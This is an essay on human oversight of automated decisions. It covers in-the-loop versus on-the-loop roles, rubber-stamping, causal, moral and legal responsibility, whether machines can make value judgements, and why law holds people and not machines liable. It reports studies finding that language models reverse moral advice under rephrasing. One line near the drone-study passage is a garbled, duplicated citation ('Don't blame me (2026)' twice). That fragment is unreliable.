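# Responsibility, autonomy and human oversight in machine decision-making

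## What is given up when a machine decides, and what is given up when a person checks it?

An automated decision is a decision about a person, or an action, that a computer system wholly or mainly determines. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse loans, employers to sort job applications, and governments to work out who qualifies for a benefit or owes tax. Some of the systems learn from data, while others apply a fixed rule, such as refusing every applicant below a certain credit score. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) covers both kinds. It is a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data. Organisations adopt automated systems mostly because they are fast, cheap and consistent.

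People still have to answer for the results when a machine decides. A slide in a 1979 IBM presentation carried the warning that nobody can hold a computer accountable, and that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023), the philosopher Trystan Goetze explains this worry using the example of a loan. An applicant turned down by a financial adviser can ask for reasons, dispute them, and complain to a supervisor or a regulator, but an applicant turned down by a program may find nobody to ask. Goetze argues that better software does not remove the difficulty, because even a very accurate system makes some errors and somebody has to answer for them.

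The usual remedy is to have a person check the machine's output. Checking takes time, which was much of what the organisation hoped to save, and the person can fall into the habit of clicking "approve" without looking closely.

### Machine autonomy

Machine autonomy is the degree to which a system selects and carries out actions without human involvement. For cars, the engineering body SAE defines six levels, from zero, where the driver does everything, to five, where the car needs no driver. At level two, the car steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road. At level three, the car also monitors the road, and the driver only has to take over when the car signals.

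Writers disagree about where automation ends and autonomy begins. Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, bases the distinction on whether a person stays in active control. Cruise control is automated because a driver supervises it, while an autonomous car makes decisions without a driver's input. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, base it on the technology and reserve "automation" for fixed rules with predictable results. A camera system that issues speeding fines with no official involved would be autonomous by Chesterman's test but automated by Liu and Xu's. Chesterman's test is more useful for questions of responsibility, because a driver who is fined cares whether anybody looked at the case, however simple the program.

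Philosophers also use "autonomy" to mean a person's capacity to act on their own thoughts and motives and to control what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) warns against confusing the two senses. A system can run for months without human help and still have no autonomy in this moral sense. Similarly, saying that a machine "decides" means only that its output determines what happens.

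### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Engineers and regulators describe a person's place in an automated process in terms of a "loop", the cycle from information to decision to effect. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, a guide for companies from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission, gives everyday examples of three arrangements.

With a human in the loop, a decision takes effect only after a person acts on it. For example, when a doctor faces an unfamiliar condition, a program lists possible diagnoses and treatments, and the doctor chooses. The PDPC adds that the program must give the doctor enough information to choose well, such as the factors it used and how heavily it weighted them.

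With a human on the loop, decisions take effect by themselves while a person watches and can intervene. The PDPC's case is satellite navigation: the device plans the route, and a driver who sees a traffic jam can change the settings on the way. (The case is a little loose, because the driver first picks a route from a list, and at that moment is in the loop.)

When the human is out of the loop, nobody oversees the machine's decisions as they take effect or can override them. An online shop recommends products this way. A bad recommendation does little harm, because the customer still decides whether to buy.

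Sources use the terms for human oversight differently. The PDPC treats "over the loop" as another name for "on the loop", whereas *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reserves it for people who set a system's objectives and review its overall performance. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a clearer test, which is whether the system still produces a decision when the person is removed. If it doesn't, the person was in the loop and worked as a gate. If it does, the person was on the loop and worked as a switch, able to redirect the process but not needed to keep it running. The paper applies this test to a well-known scale of automation. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves, so nothing happens when the human is absent. At level six, the human has a limited time to veto the suggestion, so the computer goes ahead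 if no one is there.

One machine can give people different roles in different decisions. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks for confirmation before it changes lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. It therefore makes more sense to classify each decision by the person's role in it than to classify the machine as a whole.

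The PDPC suggests that organisations choose a level of human involvement by weighing how likely and how severe the harm would be, whether people can reverse it, and whether human involvement is feasible. It notes that keeping a human in the loop is not feasible in high-speed financial trading. EDPS (2026), in a checklist on human intervention, likewise asks for stricter oversight where the risk to people is higher. Such advice is hard to follow when decisions are risky and also either urgent or very numerous.

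No choice of arrangement guarantees meaningful oversight, which needs someone with the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome. A person who clicks "approve" on every case without reading it is in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition, but they say explicitly that this person oversees nothing. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, control in the loop is the strongest and slowest kind, and it turns into rubber-stamping as the number of cases grows. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe the same change among users of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks in many steps. The agent keeps asking for permission, and users eventually stop paying attention to what they are approving.

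Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, makes this worse. The EDPS reasons that if an official accepts an output mainly because the system produced it, the process has in effect become automated, even if a person signs the decision. Whether a court would agree is a separate legal question.

### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

"Who is responsible?" can mean several things, and arguments about machines often switch between them. Causal responsibility means having helped cause an outcome. Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of praise or blame for it. Legal responsibility falls on the person or organisation that the law requires to answer for it, pay or be punished.

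A person can be causally responsible for harm without being morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* points out that this is true of a young child who causes damage, and it is also true of an adult who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. Legal responsibility serves different purposes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computing and Moral Responsibility* give as assessing liability and compensating people who were harmed. A legislature can therefore make a company pay for harm from a dangerous product even if nobody there did anything wrong. Helen Nissenbaum, a scholar of computer ethics, proposed this rule for software developers in the 1990s.

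A fatal crash in 2018 raised separate questions of cause, blame and legal liability. That March, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. In Chesterman's account, the software detected her but classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. It registered the need for emergency braking 1.3 seconds before the impact, but that function was off to avoid erratic driving. A safety driver sat at the wheel as a human on the loop, ready to take over if necessary. The car had no means of alerting her, and police concluded that she had most likely been watching a television show. The causes include the software, the choice to turn off the braking, the missing alert and the driver's inattention. How much blame each person deserves depends on what that person controlled and knew. The law has to settle who must pay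 or stand trial, even where the blame is hard to divide. Chesterman observes that most people think somebody should answer for the death but hesitate over whose fault it was.

Blame here depends on control and knowledge, the two classical conditions of moral responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) presents each as necessary and the two together as sufficient. A person must have had an adequate degree of control or freedom in acting, and must have been aware enough of what they were doing. In its example, John presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he does not seem to be to blame.

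John's ignorance may not excuse him if it was his own fault. Suppose he works at the gym, threw away the instruction booklet unread and ignored a warning sign above the button. Most philosophers think that such culpable ignorance does not excuse him, or not fully, although they disagree about whether he must have realised at the time that he was doing wrong by staying ignorant. An official who never asked how a risk score works is in much the same position as John. An official whose supplier keeps the method secret has a better excuse, though one could still ask why the office bought the system.

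Goetze argues that both conditions can fail in the loan case. Nobody controlled the decision if the program could refuse an applicant without a person's approval, and nobody knew what the program would do if it was too complicated to predict. Programmers, managers and users also share the work, so each contributed only a little. The result is a responsibility gap, a harm for which it seems someone should be responsible, though nobody meets the conditions. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that such gaps widen as people lose direct control over what machines do.

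### The trade-off as an argument

The case for thinking that speed and responsibility pull against each other runs as follows.

1. Some decisions need value judgements, that is, judgements about what is better, fairer or more important, which facts alone do not settle.
2. Machines cannot make value judgements, and they cannot answer for decisions that depend on them.
3. So a person must make or approve those decisions.
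4. A person takes time over each decision, and may not understand how the system reached its output.
5. So either speed or responsibility is lost.

Liu and Xu conclude that more human intervention makes a system less efficient, while more autonomy weakens control and blurs responsibility. They add that companies often adopt one of two extremes, either making users confirm every transaction the system recommends or disclaiming all responsibility in the service agreement.

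An organisation can spend time on a human check and still get no responsibility from it if the checker does not understand what is on the screen. Crootof and colleagues, whom the EDPS quotes, warn that a hybrid of human and machine can combine the faults of both, with people slowing the program down while its speed and rigidity prevent them from making an informed choice.

Each step can be disputed separately. Many decisions may need no fresh value judgement. Goetze grants that a loan decision which follows mechanically from a credit score could be essentially the same whether a person or a computer makes it. Somebody still had to choose the cut-off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers deny that present computers can bear moral responsibility. A minority would widen the idea of a moral agent. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, for example, proposed that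 people hold artificial agents accountable, by modifying or deleting them, without treating them as responsible.

Concluding that "a person must approve" also tacitly assumes case-level oversight, in which the person acts case by case. People can also set, test and correct the rules of the whole system, which is system-level oversight. Baum and Laux think that setting limits in advance may stay workable where a machine acts too fast for anyone to follow.

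Both Matthias and Mittelstadt and colleagues (2016) took doubts about human understanding furthest, questioning whether meaningful oversight is possible at all. By contrast, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman treats human control and computer autonomy as two separate scales and recommends designs that are high on both. If such designs exist for the decisions that matter, the conclusion does not hold.

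Making the overseer's job easier can also backfire. *Don't blame me* (2026), *Don't blame me* (2026)

One study, in which participants monitored an autonomous delivery drone, starts from a dilemma: restricting what the overseer can do may prevent more crashes but also weakens the link between the overseer's actions and the outcome, and with it the moral responsibility that was the reason for having an overseer.

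### A benefits office

An imaginary benefits office illustrates the trade-off. A computer system compares each claim with other records, gives it a fraud score and flags it if the score passes a cut-off. The system flags 2,000 claims a day. The office has ten reviewers, each with six hours a day for reviewing. A careful review takes 15 minutes, in which the reviewer reads the file, compares the records with what the claimant declared, looks for an innocent explanation and writes down a reason for the decision. The office is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to decide, and the company that built the system is the provider.

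A benefits office must decide whether to suspend a claimant's payments. Part of the decision is factual, since tax records may show a wage that the claimant did not declare. But the records may be out of date, or the claimant may be in a hardship that no document shows, and the office has to act before it knows. It must therefore decide how strong a suspicion justifies stopping money that a family needs for rent. That depends on how bad it is to pay a cheat compared with leaving an honest family with nothing, which the office cannot determine from records.

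When reviewers check the machine's flags, each flagged claim waits in a queue until a reviewer confirms or rejects the suspension. Until then, payments continue to honest and dishonest claimants alike. A named official confirms every suspension, and the claimant can ask that official for reasons. The value of those reasons depends on the review. If a manager wants the queue emptied by evening, reviewers can do it by confirming flags without reading the files.

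With the reviewers on the loop, the system suspends every flagged claim at midnight unless somebody cancels the suspension first, so no queue forms. The reviewers spend the day looking through the list for flags that seem wrong, and they have to choose which files to open, perhaps those of families with small children or those with conflicting records. A reviewer who opens a file and lets the suspension stand can explain why, but if nobody opens the file, the suspension still takes effect and it is much less clear who could explain it.

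With people out of the loop, the system suspends the payments as soon as it flags the claim, and no reviewer can stop it. The ten reviewers can do other work. A claimant who telephones reaches staff who can read out the decision but not change it. The claimant may still be able to appeal, but an appeal is a new decision, made after the money has stopped. The people with most influence over the outcome are the managers who chose the cut-off and the engineers who designed the score, few of whom will see a claimant's file. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described this shift in public administration in 2002, with responsibility moving from "street-level" officials, who meet the citizen, to "system-level" ones, who turn the law into software.

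## Can a machine make a value judgement?

The argument for the trade-off depends on the claim that machines cannot make value judgements. If the claim is true, the benefits office cannot let the computer decide when suspicion outweighs a family's need. But people use the phrase "making a value judgement" for at least three different abilities, and the claim is much more plausible for some than for others.

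A machine makes a value judgement in the least demanding sense when it produces an evaluative verdict. A program that grades an essay B, or prints that a claimant deserves a second chance, has done this, whatever went on inside it.

A rule can settle a conflict between people's interests. When a benefit claim is under suspicion, for example, the claimant wants the payment to continue and taxpayers want it to stop if the claim is false. Applying a rule about when suspicion outweighs need settles whether the payment continues.

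The most demanding ability is holding a value for reasons that others can ask one to defend. An official who thinks a family's rent matters more than some lost public money can explain why, listen to an objection, and perhaps accept it.

### Weizenbaum and Moor

In the 1960s, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords in what a user typed and turning them into questions. According to David Berry's *The Limits of Computation* (2023), Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly users became emotionally involved with it. In his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he separated judgement from calculation. He wrote that a computer reaches a decision by logic alone, and that the logic allows only one outcome, so "judgment" is the wrong word for it. Just Tech's summary of the book, also titled *Computer Power and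 Human Reason*, describes the same contrast as one between deciding, which a programmer can reduce to computation, and choosing, which also draws on things like emotion.

*Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes a passage in which Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may sometimes get them right. He objects that they would always reach them on grounds that "no human being should be willing to accept". He concludes that since nobody knew how to make a computer wise, nobody should give it tasks that demand wisdom. This claim about what people ought to do rests on the premise that no held value lies behind the computer's verdict.

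In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), the philosopher James Moor thinks that Weizenbaum simply asserted an answer to a question that needs evidence. Moor's example of a computer that really decides is Arthur Samuel's checkers program. It looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a weighted formula, and adjusted the weights over many games until it beat a champion. Moor argues that people can find out how well a computer decides by examining its record and the justifications it can supply.

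How much a decision-maker's record and justifications each count depends on the decision. A person who regularly picks winning horses needs no theory, because the record is enough. When a professor grades essays, it is hard to say which grades were "correct", so the justifications matter more. Moor points out that some computers could already supply justifications. MYCIN, a program that recommended drugs for bacterial infections, used more than 200 rules and could show a doctor which ones had led to its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable.

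Weizenbaum also regarded the computer as an outsider to human life. Moor answers that a well-informed outsider can still be competent, and that a computer may be good at treating infections without ever having had one. This argument works well for medicine, where doctor and patient mostly agree on what counts as success, but less well for prison sentences, because people who disagree about a sentence often disagree about what sentences are for.

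Competence does not settle everything for Moor either. He considers three limits on computers and rejects them all:

- They should never make decisions that people want to make. But a medical program might save many lives by making them.
- They should never make decisions that people make better. But the work might be so dull or dangerous that it would be kinder to accept a slightly worse machine.
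- They should never make decisions that people cannot override. But if computers drove safely and accidents soared whenever passengers took over, there would be a good case for locking the controls.

Moor keeps only one prohibition, that computers should never decide our basic goals and values or the priorities among them. People want computers to serve their ends, and they would have no further standard for checking a computer that changed those ends. Moor expects this prohibition to restrict computers very little, since people rarely revise their basic goals.

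Deborah Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, replies that nobody could follow the prohibition, because values are intertwined with the decisions computers make. The benefits office example seems to support Johnson's view. Any cut-off for suspending payments ranks an honest family's rent against public money, even though nobody asked the software to do so.

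### How good are a language model's verdicts?

Chatbots now give moral advice, so researchers can test their verdicts much as Moor suggested. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) took dilemmas from "The Ethicist", the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice column in the New York Times, and asked Americans to rate his advice and that of OpenAI's GPT-4o. On average, people rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The study measured readers' opinions of the advice rather than whether it was right, and a fluent style may explain part of their preference.

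A competent judge should also give the same answer when only the wording of a question changes. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) examined this in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They first put 22 dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models gave more altruistic answers than people did when self-interest conflicted with the common good. They also favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did when breaking a moral rule would have produced a better result overall.

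A second study, with 474 people, varied the phrasing of the questions so that "yes" to one version meant the same as "no" to the other. Most of the models tended to answer "no" to both versions, so rephrasing a question reversed their advice. The human participants showed no such tendency. The researchers think both biases probably come from fine-tuning, the later stage of training that turns a model into a chatbot.

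This would be a serious fault in the benefits office, where a reviewer might ask such a model whether to stop a payment, then whether to keep paying, and get a no both times. Newer models have replaced the ones in these studies and may not have this fault.

Both studies examine verdicts, and high ratings show that people like those verdicts, not whether the model holds any value. The changes in verdict when a question is rephrased are more informative, because someone whose answer depends on the phrasing is neither applying a rule consistently nor acting on a settled value. Consistent answers would not prove that the model holds values, however, since a pocket calculator is also consistent.

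### Can moral judgement be reduced to rules?

A machine can settle a conflict by rule only if somebody can supply the rule. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) discuss weapons that select and attack targets without human control in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. They argue that no list of principles can fully capture moral judgement, and that a programmed machine therefore could not exercise it.

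John McDowell wrote in 1979 that however subtle a moral code is, cases will turn up where applying it mechanically seems wrong. Jonathan Dancy goes further and holds that good moral judgement responds to the particular case without relying on general principles. Many philosophers who believe in principles still think that applying them takes judgement.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that programmers must write down the principles a machine follows. *Should we stop killer robots?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015) objects that machine learning does not require this. Developers supply many example cases and a statistical procedure, and the machine extracts a pattern from them. So McDowell could be right that moral principles cannot be codified, and a machine could still learn to give the verdicts a sensible person would give. Language models have strengthened this objection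 since 2015, because nobody wrote a rulebook for the moral advice that Americans rated above a professional's.

Carissa Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that a machine would still be following a stand-in for morality. Suppose a programmer wants a robot to avoid causing suffering and tells it not to make people cry. Vaccinating a child is right even though it makes the child cry. The programmer can add an exception for vaccines, but there will always be another case nobody thought of.

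People who work from a manual have this trouble as well, so the practical question is whether people or machines make more mistakes, and how bad those mistakes are. Philosophical Disquisitions imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and misreads the battlefield, and a machine with no moral judgement that picks the wrong target 5% of the time. It is hard to tell the people who would be shot by mistake that they should prefer the soldier. Purves and colleagues accept that machines may make fewer mistakes of fact and of execution, so they need a separate argument about motives.

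Machines can settle conflicts when ordinary rules apply to ordinary cases, as tax computers do every day. Some laws bar automation where an official has discretion, so people decide the cases that the rules do not settle.

### Who chose the cut-off?

Even when a machine applies a rule perfectly, people have usually made the important choices beforehand. Moor imagines a company spokesman who announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer only worked out which 20% of the staff had the least seniority. Managers chose the 20% figure, and they chose to use seniority rather than, say, family circumstances or performance.

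People make several such choices before the benefits office's software flags anyone. They decide whether forgetting to declare a week's wages counts as fraud. They choose which records the system compares, and so single out people whose lives produce untidy records. They also decide how to weigh wrongly flagging someone against missing a case of fraud.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that even accepting a factual hypothesis involves weighing the consequences of error. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we should want far more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

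For the benefits office, the weighing takes a few lines of arithmetic. Let p be the probability that a flagged claim is fraudulent. Let C_wrong be the cost of stopping an honest claimant's payment and C_miss the cost of continuing to pay a dishonest one, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If the office stops the payment, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_wrong. If it keeps paying, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Stopping is therefore the better choice when

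(1 − p) × C_wrong < p × C_miss

Adding p × C_wrong to both sides gives C_wrong < p × (C_wrong + C_miss), so the office should stop the payment when

p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss)

If a wrongful stop is four times as bad as a missed fraud, the threshold is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. If the two are equally bad, it is 0.5.

If 100 claims each have a 0.7 probability of fraud, about 30 of the claimants are honest. If a missed fraud counts as one unit of harm and a wrongful stop as four, stopping all 100 payments does 120 units of harm, while continuing them does 70. If both errors count as one unit, stopping does 30 units of harm and becomes the better choice. The records, software and probabilities are the same in both calculations.

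The formula can also be used in reverse. An office that uses a threshold t is in effect treating a wrongful stop as t / (1 − t) times as bad as a missed fraud, even if it has never discussed how the two compare. A threshold of 0.9 means nine times as bad, and a threshold of 0.25 means a third as bad.

This reading assumes that the scores are real probabilities, so that about 80% of the claims scored 0.8 turn out to be fraudulent. A score that only ranks claims from less to more suspicious does not give the probability of fraud. A single ratio also gives every wrongful stop the same weight, although losing a month's money is far worse for a family with no savings.

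A minister or manager may have set the ratio deliberately, and could then defend it. It may be a default in the supplier's software. A developer who tuned the system to get as many cases right as possible has given both errors equal weight, perhaps without noticing. Or a manager may have picked the cut-off that produced as many flags as the staff could handle, in which case the staffing budget determined how much weight a wrongful stop was given.

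Richard Jeffrey's reply to Rudner, *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), suggests a way to keep the choice visible. Jeffrey argued that scientists do not have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can assign probabilities and leave the decision to whoever has to act. One hypothesis may matter to many decisions with different stakes. For example, a batch of polio vaccine might go to children or to animals, and no single level of confidence suits both. Rudner had anticipated this argument and held that a scientist who states a probability has already accepted that the evidence supports that figure.

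On Jeffrey's plan, the software would report a probability, such as 0.7, and a named person or a legislature would set the ratio that determines the threshold for acting. I think this is sensible, even if Rudner is right that some judgement goes into the probability. But an office can only divide the work this way if its software does nothing but report. If the system suspends payments by itself, the threshold has to be built into it.

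### Does a machine need feelings to hold a value?

Setting the ratio requires someone who can hold a value and defend it, and this is where the case against machines is strongest. In their second argument, Purves and colleagues say that even if a weapon always attacked the right targets, it would not do so for the right reasons, which they think matters morally.

They compare a machine with a racist who joins a just war because he hates the enemy's ethnic group, but who obeys every rule and kills only legitimate targets. Most of us would be uneasy about sending him, or a soldier who feels nothing at all. They think a machine is in the same position because it doesn't treat anything as a reason.

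Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, calls the argument unsound, and the comparison with the racist does look weak. The racist has a bad motive, while the machine has none, and some of our unease may be about what he would do if nobody were watching. Purves and colleagues present their objection as one strong reason among others, not as grounds for an absolute ban, so a large reduction in mistakes could outweigh it. They concede, for example, that landmines able to tell soldiers from civilians would in that respect be better than ordinary ones.

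Véliz tries to explain why a machine has no reasons of its own. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity and betray its friends just as people do, but without empathy or guilt. Véliz thinks algorithms are partly like moral zombies. A being must have felt pain to understand what it means to hurt someone. Nothing matters to a being that feels nothing, so it cannot value anything or act for moral reasons. When a robot carries a stranger's shopping, it is following an instruction, and the strain in the stranger's arms gives it no reason to help. Its "values" are at most "items on a list", possibly with numbers attached, which fairly describes C_wrong and C_miss in a computer's memory.

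Véliz argues that more intelligence would not help a machine. Psychopaths can be highly intelligent, but in Véliz's view they cannot appreciate morality because they lack remorse and sympathy.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, disagrees at almost every step. Semler argues that a moral agent must be able to act intentionally, have moral concepts, and understand and respond to moral reasons, and that none of this requires experience. Someone who had never felt pain could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing it is bad, and how it changes what people do, which is enough to know one's obligations.

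To show what responding to reasons involves, Semler describes Aleks, whose quick way home would injure a bystander. Aleks has to notice the bystander, count the injury against the quick route, and be ready to choose differently if the facts were different. Moral understanding also requires skills such as explaining in one's own words why an act is wrong and reaching the right conclusion in a similar new case. Semler suggests that psychopaths may simply be bad moral agents, who understand morality but are not moved by it.

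Although they disagree, Véliz and Semler both appeal to David Hume. Véliz takes from Hume the view that belief alone never moves anyone to act morally, and that feeling has to provide the motivation. Semler uses a modern Humean account in which a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action, whether or not it feels like anything. Much of their dispute is about whether caring about something is a feeling or a role in producing action.

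Semler's version has the advantage that people could test for it, whereas it is hard to say what behaviour would convince Véliz that a machine feels. But Semler argues only that an unconscious moral agent is possible, not that any existing system is one.

In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) use a similar standard to distinguish minimal agents, which have something like beliefs and goals and can act on them, from moral agents, which can also recognise and act on moral reasons. They note that most writers consider autonomous machines to be minimal agents.

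A language model can readily generate a defence of its verdict. The test of whether it has made a value judgement is whether the reasons in that defence contributed to the verdict, and whether a good objection would change the next one. A model whose advice reverses when a question is rephrased does badly on this test, because a change in wording is not a moral reason to change the advice.

People also disagree about whether anyone should try to build machines that can make value judgements. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that a machine that is both generally intelligent and good will have to make its own moral judgements. Sparrow's *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021) argues that projects to build ethics into machines rest on a mistaken idea of what ethics is.

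### Morality without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, avoid the question of feelings by requiring less of a moral agent. They define an agent as anything that can change its state both in response to a stimulus and without one, and can alter the rules by which it changes. Whether something meets these conditions depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer chooses to consider.

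An agent is a moral agent if its actions can do good or evil. The observer sets a limit on the chosen features, and the agent is good if all its actions stay within that limit and evil if any of them crosses it. In the benefits office, the limit might be a certain number of wrongful suspensions a month. A moral agent does not need free will, mental states or responsibility, so animals and organisations can be moral agents too.

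*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* uses the idea of levels to argue against treating some programs as moral agents. A program may look self-directed to its user, while its designer can see that it runs on a fixed table it cannot modify. The paper argues that, at the designer's level, such a program is not a moral agent, and the designer bears full responsibility for what it does.

Véliz rejects the whole approach, on the grounds that calling someone a moral agent already implies that praise and blame can fit them. Véliz also worries that if people start blaming algorithms, those who designed, commissioned and supervised them may escape blame. Punishing a robot, in Véliz's view, would be only for show, because locking it in a cell deprives it of nothing it values. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* gives a more hopeful view of blaming machines, and argues for military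 robots that can interpret human blame and respond to it.

Floridi and Sanders separate moral agency from responsibility, so calling the fraud system an evil agent does not excuse anyone in the office. But the label then does little for a claimant who has lost a month's rent and wants someone held responsible.

Moor is open to computers making decisions, but he agrees with Véliz here. He writes that computers can be causally responsible for what they decide, but that they are not morally or legally responsible, and "one cannot sue a computer". The people who hand a decision over therefore have to keep asking how anyone has shown that the computer is competent, and why it serves their values better than a person would. Moor feared that economic pressure would stop them from asking.

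## Why does the law hold people, and not machines, responsible?

Anyone harmed by a machine has to find a person or an organisation to sue. In *The Responsibility of Intelligent Artifacts*, Wein (1992) describes how a Colorado man named Stagg deposited $608 in a cash machine on 4 January and got a receipt wrongly dated 4 March. When an overdraft notice arrived in April, Stagg told the bank about the mistake, but the bank accused him of theft and he spent two days in jail. Nobody thought of suing the cash machine, and Stagg later recovered $50,000, of which the bank's president paid $19,000 and its vice-president $1,000.

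### Why a machine cannot be a defendant

A defendant has to be a legal person, meaning someone or something that can have legal rights and duties. Human beings and companies are both legal persons. Since companies have no feelings, whether machines can feel does not settle whether a court could try one. The philosopher John Dewey argued in 1926 that a legal person is whatever bears rights and duties. He saw no point in giving duties to a molecule or a tree, because it would behave exactly the same without them.

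Duties change how a company behaves because its owners don't want a court to take its money. A machine owns nothing, and Giuffrida (2019), in *Liability for AI Decision-Making*, points out that making an AI system a legal person would be pointless unless it could hold assets, directly or through somebody acting for it, because otherwise an injured person could win in court and have nothing to collect. Punishment would fail too, since a machine has no money for a fine and, as Véliz argued, nothing to lose in prison. A court could order a company to delete a program, but the loss would fall on the company.

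Courts treat machines as tools. In Wein's example, if an employee making a delivery hits a pedestrian with the company truck, the employee and the employer are liable, but the truck is not. Wein expected this approach to become harder to maintain as machines took over people's jobs, and proposed that some unattended machines, such as automatic defibrillators, could have legal duties without rights.

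The European Parliament considered something similar in its resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). The Parliament said that existing rules work when somebody can trace a robot's action back to a person who could have foreseen and avoided it, but worried that a robot that learns from its own experience may do things nobody foresaw. It asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to study six possible solutions, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a public register of robots. The sixth was to give the most sophisticated robots, in the long run, the status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. The resolution also states that, for now, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot.

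The EU did not adopt the proposal to give AI systems legal personality. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against it in 2018. An expert group advising the European Commission found it unnecessary in 2019, and in October 2020 the European Parliament itself resolved that AI systems did not need it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its duties on people and organisations, mainly providers and deployers.

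An electronic person would have needed money from its maker or owner, so they would still have paid for the damage it caused, but possibly less than if they had been liable themselves. Suppose a company gives its robot a fund of €100,000 and the robot does €1 million of damage. If only the robot is liable, the victims lose €900,000. Compulsory insurance can compensate victims without limiting the company's liability in this way or treating the robot as a person.

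### Fault, employment and defective products

Most claims over a machine's decision rest on somebody's fault, usually negligence. To establish negligence, the injured person has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable loss.

American courts often judge what care was reasonable with a formula named after the judge Learned Hand. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

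B < P × L

A hospital might use a program to look for tumours in scans. If the program misses a dangerous tumour in one scan out of 10,000, and each miss does $1 million of harm, the expected harm (P × L) is $100 per scan. If a radiologist can check a scan for $20, the hospital is negligent to skip the check.

That calculation assumes the radiologist would catch every miss. If the program relies on patterns too faint for the human eye, the radiologist might catch only one miss in ten. The check then prevents $10 of expected harm and costs $20, so a hospital that skips it is no longer careless by the formula. Htin argues similarly in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that B approaches infinity when a clinician has to verify something that only the machine can perceive. The better the machine is compared with its human checker, the harder it is to prove that skipping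 the check was negligent.

Opacity, which means that people cannot see how a system reached its output, also makes carelessness harder to prove. After an ordinary accident, an expert can find the failed part, such as a sheared bolt, and ask whether a competent engineer would have foreseen the problem. Htin argues that with deep learning, even the developers may be unable to reconstruct what went wrong, which tempts courts to infer carelessness from the bad result.

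Several organisations may also hold different parts of the evidence. Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* describes companies that log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, settings or thresholds behind a particular result. Suppliers update their models, so a system tested in spring may behave differently in autumn. An organisation that is legally required to explain a refused loan may be unable to find out why its system refused it.

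Htin proposes that courts presume negligence when a system causes harm that nobody can explain, unless the developer proves that it followed a recognised standard for managing risk. This would spare victims a nearly impossible investigation. But it would also reward good paperwork, and a developer can follow a standard fully and still sell a system that injures people.

A second route is through employment, since an employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The claimant must prove that the employee committed a wrong and was doing the job at the time. Wein explains the rule as a policy of making the party that can afford it compensate the victim.

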